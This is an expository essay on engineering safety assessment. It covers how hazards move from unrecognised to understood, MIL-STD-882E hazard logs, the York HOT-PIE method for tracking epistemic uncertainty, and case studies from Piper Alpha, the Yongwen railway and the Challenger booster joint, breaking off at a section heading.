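# Moving hazards from unknown unknowns to known unknowns to known knowns in safety assessment

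## Unrecognised, unresolved and resolved hazards

A safety assessment is a study of how a system could cause harm, how often and how badly, and whether that is acceptable. Engineers write them for aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and more recently for software that learns from data. In every such study, the writers can assess only the dangers they have thought of, and they know very little about some of those. Dangers that nobody on the team has thought of are called "unknown unknowns". Those that the team has noticed but does not yet understand are "known unknowns", and those it understands well enough to decide on are "known knowns". Much of the work of safety engineering is moving dangers from the first category towards the third, and occasionally moving one back.

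Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrases "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing about Iraq in February 2002, but people in American defence procurement were already using them in 1968. In *None too solid* (1993), an article on medical ignorance, Kerwin listed both alongside error (what we think we know but do not), tacit knowing (what we do not know we know), taboo and denial. The additional categories matter for safety because a danger can be missing from an assessment when somebody is wrong about it, when nobody asked the person who knows, or when raising it would be unwelcome.

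### Hazard, risk and two kinds of uncertainty

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. For example, a wet floor is a hazard, and a fall is the harmful event it can lead to. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, calls the harmful event a "mishap". Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its likelihood.

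The Department grades severity in four categories, from Negligible up to Catastrophic, which covers any death and any loss of $10 million or more. It grades likelihood in five levels, from Frequent down to Improbable, and adds a sixth, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix converts each pair of grades into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A mishap that could kill but is Improbable, which generally means a probability of less than one in a million, is a Medium risk. Assessors may not use training, warnings or protective equipment to justify a grade of Eliminated, because the hazard still exists. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures.

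The matrix has no level for an unknown probability. Where assessors lack figures, the Department tells them to choose a level from verbal descriptions, such as "Unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". The letter they enter does not show whether they based it on years of operating records or on a short discussion.

Risk analysts describe that difference by separating two kinds of uncertainty. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call them aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose that a pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts, and that a long run of records supports the figure. The uncertainty about whether the next start will fail is aleatory,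 and more records will not reduce it. Now suppose that the pump is a new design that has started twenty times without trouble. There is now also epistemic uncertainty about the failure rate itself, which more trials will reduce.

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) note in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* that some ecologists classify randomness as epistemic uncertainty, since a process may look random only because observers lack information about it. For a safety assessment, the useful test is whether more evidence would change the estimate.

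### Awareness and understanding

The vocabulary of knowns and unknowns describes four states of a hazard, which depend on whether the assessors are aware of it and whether anybody understands it. Understanding a hazard here means having evidence about its causes, severity and likelihood.

| | Somebody has the evidence | Nobody has the evidence yet |
|---|---|---|
| In the assessment | Resolved hazard (known known) | Unresolved hazard (known unknown) |
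| Missing from the assessment | Unknown known | Unrecognised hazard (unknown unknown) |

A resolved hazard can still be large. If a type of machine injures one operator a year, and decades of records confirm it, the hazard is resolved. The risk may well be intolerable, and the evidence allows a manager to say so. An unresolved hazard may turn out to be trivial. Drouin and colleagues describe a real open question about how the seals of the main coolant pumps in a pressurised-water reactor behave once they lose their cooling. Engineers have recognised the problem and included it in their models, but they have had to assume how the pump would fail.

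An unknown known is a hazard that someone has documented in another plant, company or field but that is missing from the current assessment. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, uses the term this way, for knowledge that others have but we do not. Kerwin's tacit knowing is a similar concept. The two overlap in a large organisation, because a night-shift operator may have known for years about a sticking valve that the assessors at head office have never heard of.

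Whether a hazard is "unknown" always depends on who is assessing it and when. Aven includes this dependence in his definition of a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to one's own knowledge or beliefs. The same fault can be a resolved hazard for the manufacturer, an unresolved one for the regulator and an unrecognised one for the customer, and this can change as soon as one of them shares what it knows with another. When someone claims after an accident that nobody could have known about the hazard, it is worth asking who did not know and when.

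Other sources define the four categories differently. *Forecasting Unknown-Unknowns by Boosting the Risk Radar within the Risk Intelligent Organisation* (Marshall et al., 2018) bases them on two kinds of risk knowledge, abstract and concrete. ISO 21448, a standard for automated driving, sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

Nuclear engineers' main tool is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts work out the chains of events that could lead to an accident such as core damage and estimate how often each would occur. According to Bensi and colleagues, Vesely and Rasmuson divided the epistemic uncertainty in such models into three parts in the 1980s. Parameter uncertainty concerns the model's numerical inputs, such as failure rates. Model uncertainty arises where experts disagree about how to represent something, as with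 the pump seals. Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the model leaves out.

Some of these omissions are deliberate. A plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may have left out accidents during shutdown. Drouin and colleagues recommend extending the model or carrying out a bounding analysis, which checks whether the missing item could matter even under pessimistic assumptions. Analysts cannot do this for an omission that nobody has noticed. Drouin and colleagues accept that the calculation will never contain everything, so they also rely on methods outside it, such as safety margins (strength or capacity beyond what the calculations call for), and on monitoring the plant and correcting what goes wrong.

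They do not fully separate known from unknown omissions. Their examples of known incompleteness include phenomena missing from a model because "their potential existence has not been recognized", which should count as unknown by their own division. The two are easy to confuse because giving an example of an unrecognised hazard requires recognising it.

### Recognition

Recognition is the step from unrecognised to unresolved, when somebody names the hazard and records it. Hazards are recognised through imagination, search or surprise, and surprise is the most harmful way. In the 1950s, investigators found that metal fatigue could destroy the de Havilland Comet's pressurised cabin very early in the aircraft's life, but only after Comet airliners had broken up in flight. Engineers already knew about metal fatigue, but the designers had not realised how quickly it would act on this structure.

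Searching for hazards is cheaper, and much of it is reading. The Department of Defense has contractors begin with a preliminary hazard list, for which they review accident reports, hazard records and lessons learned from similar and older systems. This is in effect a search for unknown knowns. A preliminary hazard analysis follows, with twenty headings under which to look for hazards, including energy sources, incompatible materials, inadvertent activation and interfaces with other systems. i2Insights' *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects* (2019) takes a similar approach to projects in general, combining six factors with six parts of a project to give thirty-six places to look. It also warns that records of past projects are a good starting point but dangerous to use as the only source.

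Four techniques come up repeatedly in safety work.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is the chemical industry's standard method for identifying hazards. A team goes through the drawings of a plant section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each combination, such as "reverse flow", the team asks what could cause it at that point and what would happen next.

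In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list every component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the whole system. The method covers broken parts thoroughly but is weak on accidents in which every part works as designed.

Fault tree analysis is a top-down method that traces one unwanted event back to combinations of simpler events, joined by AND gates (all must happen) and OR gates (any one is enough). If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, when small, approximately add at an OR gate. Somebody has to name the unwanted event before the analysis can begin, so a fault tree is more useful for explaining a recognised hazard than for finding a new one.

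System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram of the system's controllers, including people, that shows what each one controls and what feedback it receives. They then ask, for each command, whether harm could follow if it is missing, comes when it should not, comes at the wrong time, stops too soon or goes on too long.

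No hazard identification method can guarantee that every hazard has been found. A HAZOP team may consider the right guide word and still fail to think of the cause of a hazard.

### Resolution and reopening

Moving a hazard from unresolved to resolved requires evidence about what it does and how likely it is. Imagination is of little use at this step except in designing the test. In the Comet inquiry, the crashes had led investigators to suspect the cabin, so they put a fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly, as flights would have done, until the cabin gave way. The test showed how the cabin failed and roughly how soon.

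Marshall et al. want organisations to work at changing unknown unknowns into known knowns. The aim is sound, but it passes over the stage in between, where a hazard can remain a known unknown for years. Meanwhile, somebody has to decide whether to restrict the system, add a margin or carry on as before. Assuming an answer can shorten the wait, but researchers at York have set out three ways in which an assumption can hide an uncertainty. It is better to choose a trigger point in advance, such as a date, an event or a measured value, at which the team must look at the unresolved hazard again.

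A resolved hazard can be reopened, meaning returned to the unresolved state, when new evidence comes in or when the system or its use changes. Aven's black swans include events that people had considered but judged too improbable to worry about. These would be closed entries in a hazard record, and Kerwin would class them as error.

The Department of Defense provides for both causes of reopening. Once a system is in service, accident reports, users' comments and experience with similar systems may show that a hazard is more or less risky than its rating. Changes to hardware, software, users or missions may also make the rating wrong, so the Department requires procedures for telling the people managing risk about such changes. If the rating changes, the responsible authority must formally accept the new risk. This safeguard is useful, but an authority can accept a revised rating without anyone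 having found out why the old one was wrong.

Accepting a hazard's risk is different from resolving the hazard. An official can accept the risk of an unresolved hazard, knowing that the evidence is thin, and in urgent cases this may be reasonable. When a hazard is unrecognised, the passengers bear its risk without anyone having decided to accept it.

### The hazard log

All this bookkeeping takes place in a hazard log, the running record of each hazard, its status, its owner, the evidence about it and the actions taken. The Department of Defense calls it a hazard tracking system and requires every programme to keep one. The compulsory contents are the hazards, the mishaps they could lead to, the risk assessments, the safety measures considered and chosen, the status of each hazard, the verification that the measures work, and the acceptances of risk. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a set of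 slides from the National Defense Industrial Association, separates these from the longer list in Task 106, which applies only where a contract calls for it. (Catalogues list a later text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the current edition; the fields here are those of 2012.)

An invented example shows what an entry looks like. The system is a driverless airport shuttle, and the fields come from Task 106.

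| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Low sun blinds the sensor that detects people in the doorway |
| Applicability | Cars with release 4 of the door software |
| System mode | Boarding |
| Causal factor | Operating environment |
| Mishap and effects | Doors close on a passenger and the car moves off; possible death |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic, Occasional: High |
| Target risk | Catastrophic, Improbable: Medium |
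| Mitigation measures | Sunshade; second sensor at another angle |
| Status | Open |
| Verification method | Bench test with a lamp; door trials at sunset |
| Action person | Door systems engineer |
| Risk acceptance | None so far |
| Management log | 3 March: entry opened after a cleaner's report |

The "Occasional" rating in this entry is a guess, but Task 106 includes no field for the strength of the evidence behind a rating. It also has no field for the finding that would settle the question or for a trigger point. Programmes can add such fields on their own initiative.

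The Department holds that past data cannot be used to estimate the failure probability of a single software function, so it specifies the analysis and testing that a programme must do instead. It requires more of this work for functions that have more control over dangerous hardware. A programme that skips the work on the most critical functions must record their contribution to risk as High, whereas an ordinary entry would allow an optimistic guess.

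The log is also an input to the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case can cover only what is in the log.

### What honest recognition does to the numbers

The shuttle example also shows why people may prefer not to open the entry. The figures, like the system, are invented. Before the cleaner's report, the shuttle's resolved hazards add up to 2 fatal accidents per million hours of operation. The engineers then recognise the sensor problem, but they have so little evidence that they can only put its rate between 0.1 and 100 per million hours. Since the rates of separate hazards add, the upper bound for the shuttle is now 2 + 100 = 102 per million hours, which is 51 times the earlier total even though the shuttle itself has not changed.

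Drouin and colleagues note that many nuclear guidelines use the mean of the uncertainty distribution rather than an upper bound. This makes the jump smaller but does not remove it. If the engineers treat every factor of ten in the range as equally likely, the mean for a range from *a* to *b* is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). For the sensor problem that gives 99.9 / 6.91, or about 14.5 per million hours, and about 16.5 for the whole shuttle.

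Testing comes next, and waiting for accidents would take too long. If accidents occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of no accidents in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is no more than one per million hours, the operator would need about 3 million hours without an accident. Thirty shuttles, each running 6,000 hours a year, would take almost seventeen years to reach that total.

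The engineers therefore split the hazard into parts, as in a fault tree. They test the sensor on the bench and at sunset and find that it is blind for at most one thousandth of the operating time. They find from door records that a person stands in the closing doorway, and the backup force sensor misses them, at most once in a thousand hours. Multiplying the two figures gives at most 1 accident per million hours. This is valid only if blindness and crowded doorways are unrelated, but the evening rush may well coincide with low sun, so the engineers have to take the doorway figure from the rush hour.

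| Accidents per million hours (invented) | Lower bound | Mean | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recognition | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After recognition | 2.1 | 16.5 | 102 |
| After testing | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3 |

The real rate was the same throughout, somewhere between 2.1 and 3 per million hours. The estimate of 2 looked precise but was too low, and the real rate fell within the alarmingly wide range of 2.1 to 102. If the airport's limit were 10 per million hours, the shuttle would have passed on the estimate of 2 and failed on both the mean and the upper bound of the range. A rival whose engineers never asked about low sun would still report a rate of 2 and pass.

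Recognising a hazard makes an assessment look worse, and whoever reports it faces the consequences immediately. The assessment improves only later, if someone pays for the tests. i2Insights lists punishing people who bring bad news, covering up failures and making some topics taboo among the obstacles to finding unknown unknowns. Faults of character or culture sometimes explain this behaviour. But even without them, a manager with a limit to meet and a launch date to keep has reason to discourage the cleaner's report, as long as reviewers compare the totals without asking how hard each team has looked for hazards.

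## The York method for recording and tracking uncertainty

People can leave a hazard out of an assessment without meaning to. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), computer scientists at the University of York, give an invented example in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*. Engineers, managers and operators meet before a flight trial. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment will work in a certain flight profile, but nobody knows, because its procedures omit its operating limits. The project managers noticed this gap during the design phase and never followed it up. A junior engineer suspects that the pilot will have too much to do and may be distracted, but is unsure whether this matters and keeps quiet.

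Both concerns are lost in the meeting. The missing limits were a known unknown that nobody was responsible for resolving, and one person had thought of the distraction but it was not in the assessment. Leong and colleagues designed a method for recording such concerns while they are only plausible and revisiting them when better information arrives. Leong (2018) describes the method in full in a doctoral thesis, *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment for Safety-Critical Systems*, which Kelly and Alexander supervised.

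The problem arose in the Republic of Singapore Air Force, where Leong served as an engineer. Its safety analysts repeatedly mentioned lack of knowledge when discussing their common worries. An assessment might rely on a trial report that covered only three of four flight profiles because bad weather had prevented the last one, or go ahead without a specification that a subcontractor had yet to supply.

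Leong also describes a case in which an open question was never followed up. In July 1988 the oil platform Piper Alpha burned, and 165 of the 226 people on board died. An earlier safety audit had noted the platform's old design and concluded that the fire-fighting system needed a deeper analysis. Given the cost and the information available, nobody prioritised the analysis, and it had not been done when the fire broke out. The claim is that tracking might not have got the analysis done in time, but would have kept people from ignoring the concern before anyone had investigated it.

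This kind of uncertainty is different from a risk. In 1995 the UK Ministry of Defence ordered eight Chinook helicopters from Boeing, but the contract did not include the source code that the Ministry needed to assess them. The missing code left the Ministry's analysts less able to say how dangerous the helicopters were but, as Leong points out, it did not make the helicopters more dangerous.

A team may proceed with an uncertainty unresolved only if the risk is tolerable in the meantime, which depends partly on timing. Nobody is yet at risk from an uncertainty about a design that is still on paper, but one found in the last flight trial before service needs to be resolved quickly. Leong also hopes that tracking will help reduce risks that are currently intolerable. That is consistent with the rule only if the system stays out of use until the uncertainty is resolved.

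### Three ways an assumption can hide an uncertainty

When a team lacks knowledge, it usually makes an assumption and moves on. Leong distinguishes three cases in which this can go wrong.

Sometimes the team relies on an assumption without knowing it, so nobody has identified the uncertainty and the team cannot record it. The same is true of any unrecognised hazard.

Sometimes the team identifies the uncertainty but silently dismisses it. Suppose nobody has tested a new radar in winter conditions. Singapore has no winter, so the analysts reasonably drop the question. In doing so, they assume that the gap does not affect safety and needs no tracking, but they don't record that assumption. If the air force later sent the radar to a cold country, the people who made that judgement might have moved to other jobs.

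In the remaining case, the team handles the uncertainty by making an explicit assumption. An analyst who does not know how a new system will behave in every environment may write that it will operate only in situations covered by the trials. Other people can check this assumption, but Leong finds two open questions behind it: how many hours a day the system will run, and how many people it takes to operate it. If the working day is longer than the trial, or the crew larger, the team may have to look at the trial again, but someone who reads only the assumption has no reason to do so. The team should therefore record the uncertainty next to the assumption, so that reviewers can ask how much they doubt the assumption and how unsafe the system would be if it were wrong.

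An explicit assumption is probably the most deceptive of these cases in a hazard log, because it makes an unresolved hazard look resolved. Silent dismissal is worse for later readers of the log, because it leaves them no entry to question.

### Finding what to ask: the HOT-PIE checklist

Leong calls the method Target, Analysis, Goal. The team identifies an uncertainty as a target, documents an analysis of it, and then sets a goal for tracking and addressing it. The team adds these steps to whichever hazard analysis it already uses, such as STPA, FMEA or a fault tree.

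The first step uses a checklist called HOT-PIE, named after the initials of its six factors. The factors divide into fifteen headings, which together contain more than 300 causal mechanisms, or ways one thing can affect another.

| Factor | Headings | Some of the mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Manpower; mental state; action | Expertise, fatigue, distraction, omission |
| Organisation | Management; policy; resource | Supervision, incompatible goals, management of outsourced work |
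| Technology | Machine; property; support | Software, corrosion, tool design |
| Process | Nature; phase | Autonomy, cascade failure, maintenance |
| Information | Knowledge; error | Standards, assumptions, conflicting requirements |
| Environment | Physical; non-physical | Weather, noise, contracts, politics |

Leong and colleagues collected the mechanisms from the literature on more than thirty safety-related topics. They combined so many sources because each covers only its own specialism. For example, a taxonomy of human error includes complacency and confusion but omits cracked metal, and a taxonomy of component failures does the reverse.

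To use the checklist, an analyst takes two objects in the system, such as an engineer and the job of repairing a runway. The engineer falls under the human factor and the repair under process. The analyst then looks through the mechanisms for one that could link the two dangerously, and might stop at "expertise" to ask whether this engineer knows how to repair a runway. If the danger is definite, the team adds it to the hazard analysis at once. If it is plausible but the team lacks the information to judge, they record it as an uncertainty to track.

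Diagrams alone would not prompt all these questions. Leong and colleagues checked ten of the standard views, or types of diagram and description, that the UK Ministry of Defence uses to describe military systems. None represented all six factors. Eight left out the environment, and none represented human factors more than partially. An analyst who searches for hazards by studying one of these views is therefore likely to miss hazards involving bad weather or tired people.

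The 2017 paper's fullest demonstration concerns an aircraft braking on a runway. ARP 4761, an industry guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, contains a worked example about a fictitious aircraft. One of the aircraft's functions is to decelerate on the ground, and the example lists ways this could fail, including total loss of deceleration and uneven deceleration. Leong and colleagues searched for links between five objects (the aircrew, the ground crew, the aircraft's technical systems, the runway and the environment) and found three that were not obvious in the original example.

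The pilot might be distracted while the aircraft is slowing down. Separately, the tyres might hydroplane (ride on a film of water), and the automatic brake's sensor might then fail to detect that the aircraft has touched down. Both possibilities can directly affect the aircraft's design, so they go straight into the hazard analysis.

The remaining link concerns whether the ground crew, including air traffic controllers and the runway emergency team, have had enough training for bad weather and emergencies. Aircraft designers are unlikely to know this and may prefer to concentrate on the aircraft itself, so Leong and colleagues keep the question open. The concern goes away if the ground crew are later found to follow the International Civil Aviation Organization's runway safety programme, but it becomes a hazard to the landing if their emergency procedure differs from the pilots'.

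The method works best on the ground-crew question, because the team knows in advance which findings would settle it. The hydroplaning result is less impressive, because ARP 4761 had already listed wet and icy runways among the conditions to consider. The checklist helped only with the next step, which was to recognise that a wet runway could cause a sensor to miss the landing.

### Ranking by criticality and effort

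A long checklist can produce more questions than a team has time to answer, so the documentation step includes a ranking. The team first enters every recognised uncertainty into a database, whether or not it looks critical to safety. It then answers eleven questions about each one.

Two of the questions concern criticality, meaning how likely the matter is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. The other nine concern the effort needed to investigate it. They cover complexity (how complicated the system and its models are), novelty (how little earlier knowledge and experience the team can draw on) and resources (whether the team has the people, skills and time).

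The analysts turn their answers into scores between 0 and 1, where a high resource score means that resources are scarce. If the three parts of the effort have equal weight, the expected effort *E* is their mean:

*E* = (*C* + *N* + *R*) / 3

Here *C* is complexity, *N* is novelty and *R* is the scarcity of resources. Leong tries this on the question of whether the subcontractors who worked on modifications to the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, complied with the required standards. Tracing all the subcontractors is complicated (*C* = 0.8) and depends on outside companies (*R* = 0.8), but the team has plenty of practice dealing with contractors (*N* = 0.4). The expected effort is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.7.

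The team then plots criticality against expected effort on a chart with four quadrants. One strategy is to take the critical uncertainties first, starting with those that need the least effort. Teams may choose another order if their circumstances call for it, but they should write down their reasons. Leong warns against avoiding a question because it takes a lot of work to answer. If the question is critical, the amount of work is a reason to find more people.

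The criticality score is the weak part of this scheme because it combines likelihood and severity, and the team is tracking the item because it does not know enough about one or both. Leong accepts that the real risk may be higher than the estimate. Two analysts may also score the same item differently. Averaging their scores could produce a misleading order, so Leong suggests that they talk until they agree. Discussion will remove some disagreements, but it will not help much if everyone lacks the same piece of information.

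### Action plans and trigger points

In the final step, the team writes an action plan for each uncertainty it has decided to pursue. The plan begins with a monitoring technique, which is any means of detecting a change, such as a sensor, a test or a person who reads documents. It then describes a monitoring activity, which covers who will use the technique, when, and with what skills and support. For example, if the team does not know which flight profiles are safe for an aircraft, the technique could be a flight trial, and the activity could be flying beyond a certain boundary when the aircraft next operates overseas.

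The plan also sets trigger points, which may be as routine as a quarterly safety review. Finally, the team decides how it will respond, including who will review any change to the system and what resources they will need. Leong provides fifteen questions for filling in such a plan. The trigger points and the planned response would be useful additions to the MIL-STD-882E hazard log.

Plans of this kind have to outlast a single phase of a project. In British defence procurement, engineers may have finished the design by the decision point called Main Gate, before anyone has demonstrated how the forces will use the system. Leong imagines a system built to the navy's message format. If the air force later connects equipment that uses a different format, one service's message may mark a target as friendly while the other's marks it as hostile. Someone at Main Gate could have noted that the system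 might one day work with the air force, but without a record, that thought is unlikely to reach the people who connect the equipment years later.

Leong and colleagues observe that teams tend to write safety cases during deployment or operation, when the design is hard to change. They recommend starting the safety case in the design phase and adding the tracked uncertainties as the work goes on.

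### A software question from the Yongwen railway

Leong applies the whole method to several uncertainties, using a railway accident in China as the example. On the evening of 23 July 2011, train D301 from Beijing ran into the back of train D3115 from Hangzhou on the Yongwen line, near Wenzhou. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172. The direct cause was an error in the track signalling system.

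The starting point was Song and colleagues' STPA study of the accident. Their control diagram includes the train control centre, which needs correct, up-to-date data on train positions, and the automatic train protection (ATP) on board each train, which should stop it from entering an occupied section of track. They found that the control centre had not received the information that train D3115 was occupying a section, and had given train D301 permission to move. This happened because a component failure fed false information to the computer, and the design could not guarantee correct data after a lightning strike.

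Leong then applied the HOT-PIE checklist to this analysis. The component failure belongs under technology and the wrong signal under information, and software is one mechanism that could connect them. This raised questions that the STPA study had left open. How much did operators and engineers know about what the software did? Could the software fall back to a safe state when hardware failed? How would it handle a wrong signal?

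Three other searches produced questions about fatigue among maintenance workers, infrastructure support from the Shanghai Railway Bureau, and whether people could intervene when a signal was wrong. The following scores are based on fictional answers, as the thesis states.

| Uncertainty | Criticality | Complexity | Novelty | Scarcity of resources | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue among maintenance workers | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
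| Infrastructure support | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Software behaviour when a signal is wrong | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Human intervention when a signal is wrong | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under the suggested strategy, the team would begin with fatigue, which is critical and easy to investigate. It would then give extra resources to the two questions about wrong signals, and leave infrastructure support until people are free. A ranking by criticality alone would have put the software question first, the one of the four that Leong thinks might have led analysts to the signalling error. Starting with the easy question does little harm if the harder work begins at the same time, but a team with only one spare engineer would have wrongly put fatigue before the software question.

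The fatigue score also illustrates the problem with single figures. In the fictional example, the team needs information about how often maintenance is done before it can better judge how likely fatigue is to cause harm, yet the criticality score is still 0.7. A range would have shown how little the team knew, as it did for the sensor on the airport shuttle.

The action plan for the software question looks like this:

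| Part of the plan | Entry for the software question |
|---|---|
| Monitoring technique | Software engineers examine the algorithm and how it operates on trains and in stations |
| Monitoring activity | A study of manuals and documentation, possibly followed by observation of the software in service; updates at a monthly safety forum; oversight by people whom the Shanghai Railway Bureau appoints |
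| Trigger points | Engineers discover software that affects the safety of railway operation, or software that reduces risk by falling back to a safe state or flagging an abnormal signal |

The plan has people, a routine and a place to report, all of which the fire-fighting question on Piper Alpha lacked. Its two trigger points are less satisfactory. One applies when the engineers find software with a safe fallback, but neither covers the alarming result, which is that no such software exists. A monthly report might reveal this anyway, but a team should also make the bad result a trigger and set a date by which it expects an answer.

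The railway case has a larger weakness as a test of the method. Leong tries to analyse it without hindsight, treating the facts of the accident as unavailable, but the STPA study used as input already includes the two trains, the section of track and the failed component. Anyone who starts from that study needs to ask only one more question to get to the software. A fairer test would be to give analysts the railway's documents from before the accident and see what they find.

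### When tracking may stop

When a team reaches a trigger point, it repeats the risk analysis using what it has learned. The uncertainty may have shrunk by then because tests have produced results or a supplier has finalized its specification. Less uncertainty raises the team's confidence but does not by itself make the system safer, and the test results may well be bad.

An answer can also create a new uncertainty. Suppose a trial shows that an aircraft can fly all its planned profiles, and then somebody mentions that the pilot was very experienced. Nobody knows whether a junior pilot could do the same, so the team needs a new entry. Monitoring can also expose an uncertainty that nobody had thought of, and the team then has to assess its risk as well.

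If the team judges the risk unacceptable after repeating the analysis, it can change the system or how people use it. Leong compares this to adding speed bumps or warning signs at a dangerous road junction. If the risk seems acceptable but the evidence is still thin, or if better knowledge might show that the risk is lower than it looks, the team continues tracking.

Tracking may end once the team has eliminated the uncertainty, or once it is confident that the risk is acceptable despite what it still does not know. The second condition is necessary because no project can answer every question. But the rule sets no standard for how confident the team must be, so a team short of time could close almost any entry this way. Unlike a silent dismissal, though, a closed entry stays in the record, where a later reader can challenge it and reopen the question.

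### The evidence for the method

Besides the railway case, Leong added the method to a fault tree analysis and an FMEA of the wheel brakes in ARP 4761. The evaluation also included conference presentations, a check against the initial requirements, feedback from an early adaptation in industry, and one-to-one interviews that put open-ended questions to a small pool of safety analysts. A questionnaire covered costs and benefits because a numerical comparison would have been difficult. Leong concludes only that it is "plausible" that the method offers a feasible and systematic way to manage epistemic uncertainty.

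Interview evidence cannot support a much stronger conclusion, because practitioners can judge whether a procedure would fit into their work but not how many hazards it would find that their usual methods miss. Measuring that would require two groups to assess the same system, one with the checklist and one without, and later tests or service records to show which of their concerns were real.

Leong and colleagues suggested two criteria for future work, the number of safety-critical links the method identifies and the number of extra steps it requires. Both are sensible, but a team can increase the first number just by writing down more concerns. A trial would also need to count false alarms, since each one takes up time that someone could spend investigating a real hazard.

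### Can a checklist find new hazards?

The main objection to HOT-PIE is that its entries come from published literature, so the checklist cannot contain a mechanism that no researcher has described. Any hazard a team finds with the checklist is an unknown known, because somebody already knew about the mechanism.

The objection is correct about the mechanisms, but a hazard also depends on the system in which a mechanism operates. "Weather" and "equipment" are ordinary entries, but the hazard in the braking example was a particular combination of a wet runway and a sensor that has to detect touchdown. A checklist of familiar parts can therefore lead a team to a combination that nobody has recorded before. The checklist also helps with the many hazards that are not new. "Distraction" is on the list, so the person running the flight-trial meeting would have raised it as a matter of routine, and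 the junior engineer would only have had to agree.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for the claims made about the checklist. For example, a 1989 modification allowed the Nimrod to refuel in the air, but engineers fitted fuel pipes too close to other components, which created a risk of fire. Leong suggests that the entry "operating condition" might have prompted the project team to examine the change. That is possible, but the list has more than 300 entries, some as broad as "operation", "technical" and "complexity", and an analyst can match almost any accident to at least one afterwards. To show that an entry would have helped, one must show that it would have stood out from the others beforehand.

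Leong and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the checklist, because they expect it to miss some dangerous links. They place more value on the habit of looking for plausible links, which can turn a hazard that nobody has noticed into one that the team knows it does not fully understand. The warning belongs at the top of the form, because a tired team that has worked through fifteen headings may easily believe it has finished.

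### Whether the method scales

Leong and colleagues were unsure how well the method would work on larger systems, and the number of checks required supports their doubt. The five objects in the braking example form 20 ordered pairs, since each can act on the other four. Testing 300 mechanisms against every pair would take 6,000 checks. Fifty objects would form 2,450 ordered pairs and require 735,000 checks.

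Nobody would carry out all of these checks. Analysts can work from the fifteen headings instead, which reduces the fifty-object system to 36,750 checks, and they can skip pairs of unrelated objects. Skipping pairs is risky, however, because analysts who examine only the connections they already know about lose one of the main benefits of the checklist. In the railway case, the question about infrastructure support came from a pair of objects that were not connected in the original diagram.

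Leong and colleagues propose automating the way teams capture causal factors, for example with a form that feeds a spreadsheet. This would save typing, but someone would still have to judge each pair. Ranking does not reduce this work either, because a team can only rank uncertainties it has already found.

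## The Space Shuttle: a known problem left open and risks missing from the estimates

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its boosters. Engineers had recognised this hazard more than eight years earlier. Unlike the fire-fighting question on Piper Alpha, it had a written record, people working on it and a rule that managers had to review it before every flight. The Presidential Commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, published the memos, test results and testimony that show how NASA kept flying despite the hazard.

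### A joint that opened under pressure

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster from four stacked steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint", where two cases met. The primary ring took the pressure, and the secondary ring was a backup. The designers relied on putty to keep the burning gas away from both rings, and neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch them.

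In 1977 engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Thiokol had calculated that the pressure would squeeze the joint shut, but the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol reported this "joint rotation" to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. The company did not expect the rotation to cause significant trouble and planned no test to check. In October of that year Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, in January 1978 and January 1979. The second warned that the opening joint could leave the backup ring out of contact with the surface it was meant to seal against, but the Commission found no reply.

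The hazard was therefore recognised but unresolved well before the Shuttle first flew in April 1981. The missing evidence was easy to name: how far the joint opened, and whether the backup ring still sealed when it did. Marshall and Thiokol were still disputing how far the joint opened in August 1985, when they planned a "referee" test that was not finished until after the accident.

NASA graded parts by the consequences of their failure. According to the Presidential Commission, the failure of a Criticality 1 part would kill people or destroy the vehicle, and 1R marked such parts that had a backup. In November 1980 NASA classed the joint as 1R, although its entry for the joint recorded that nobody knew whether the backup would seal once the pressure had passed about 40 per cent of its maximum. Marshall changed the class to 1 on 17 December 1982. NASA required such systems to survive a single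 failure, so the joint now needed a waiver, which headquarters signed on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst combinations of dimensions, but nobody wrote this belief into the entry or the waiver, where someone could have challenged it.

### Erosion enters the record

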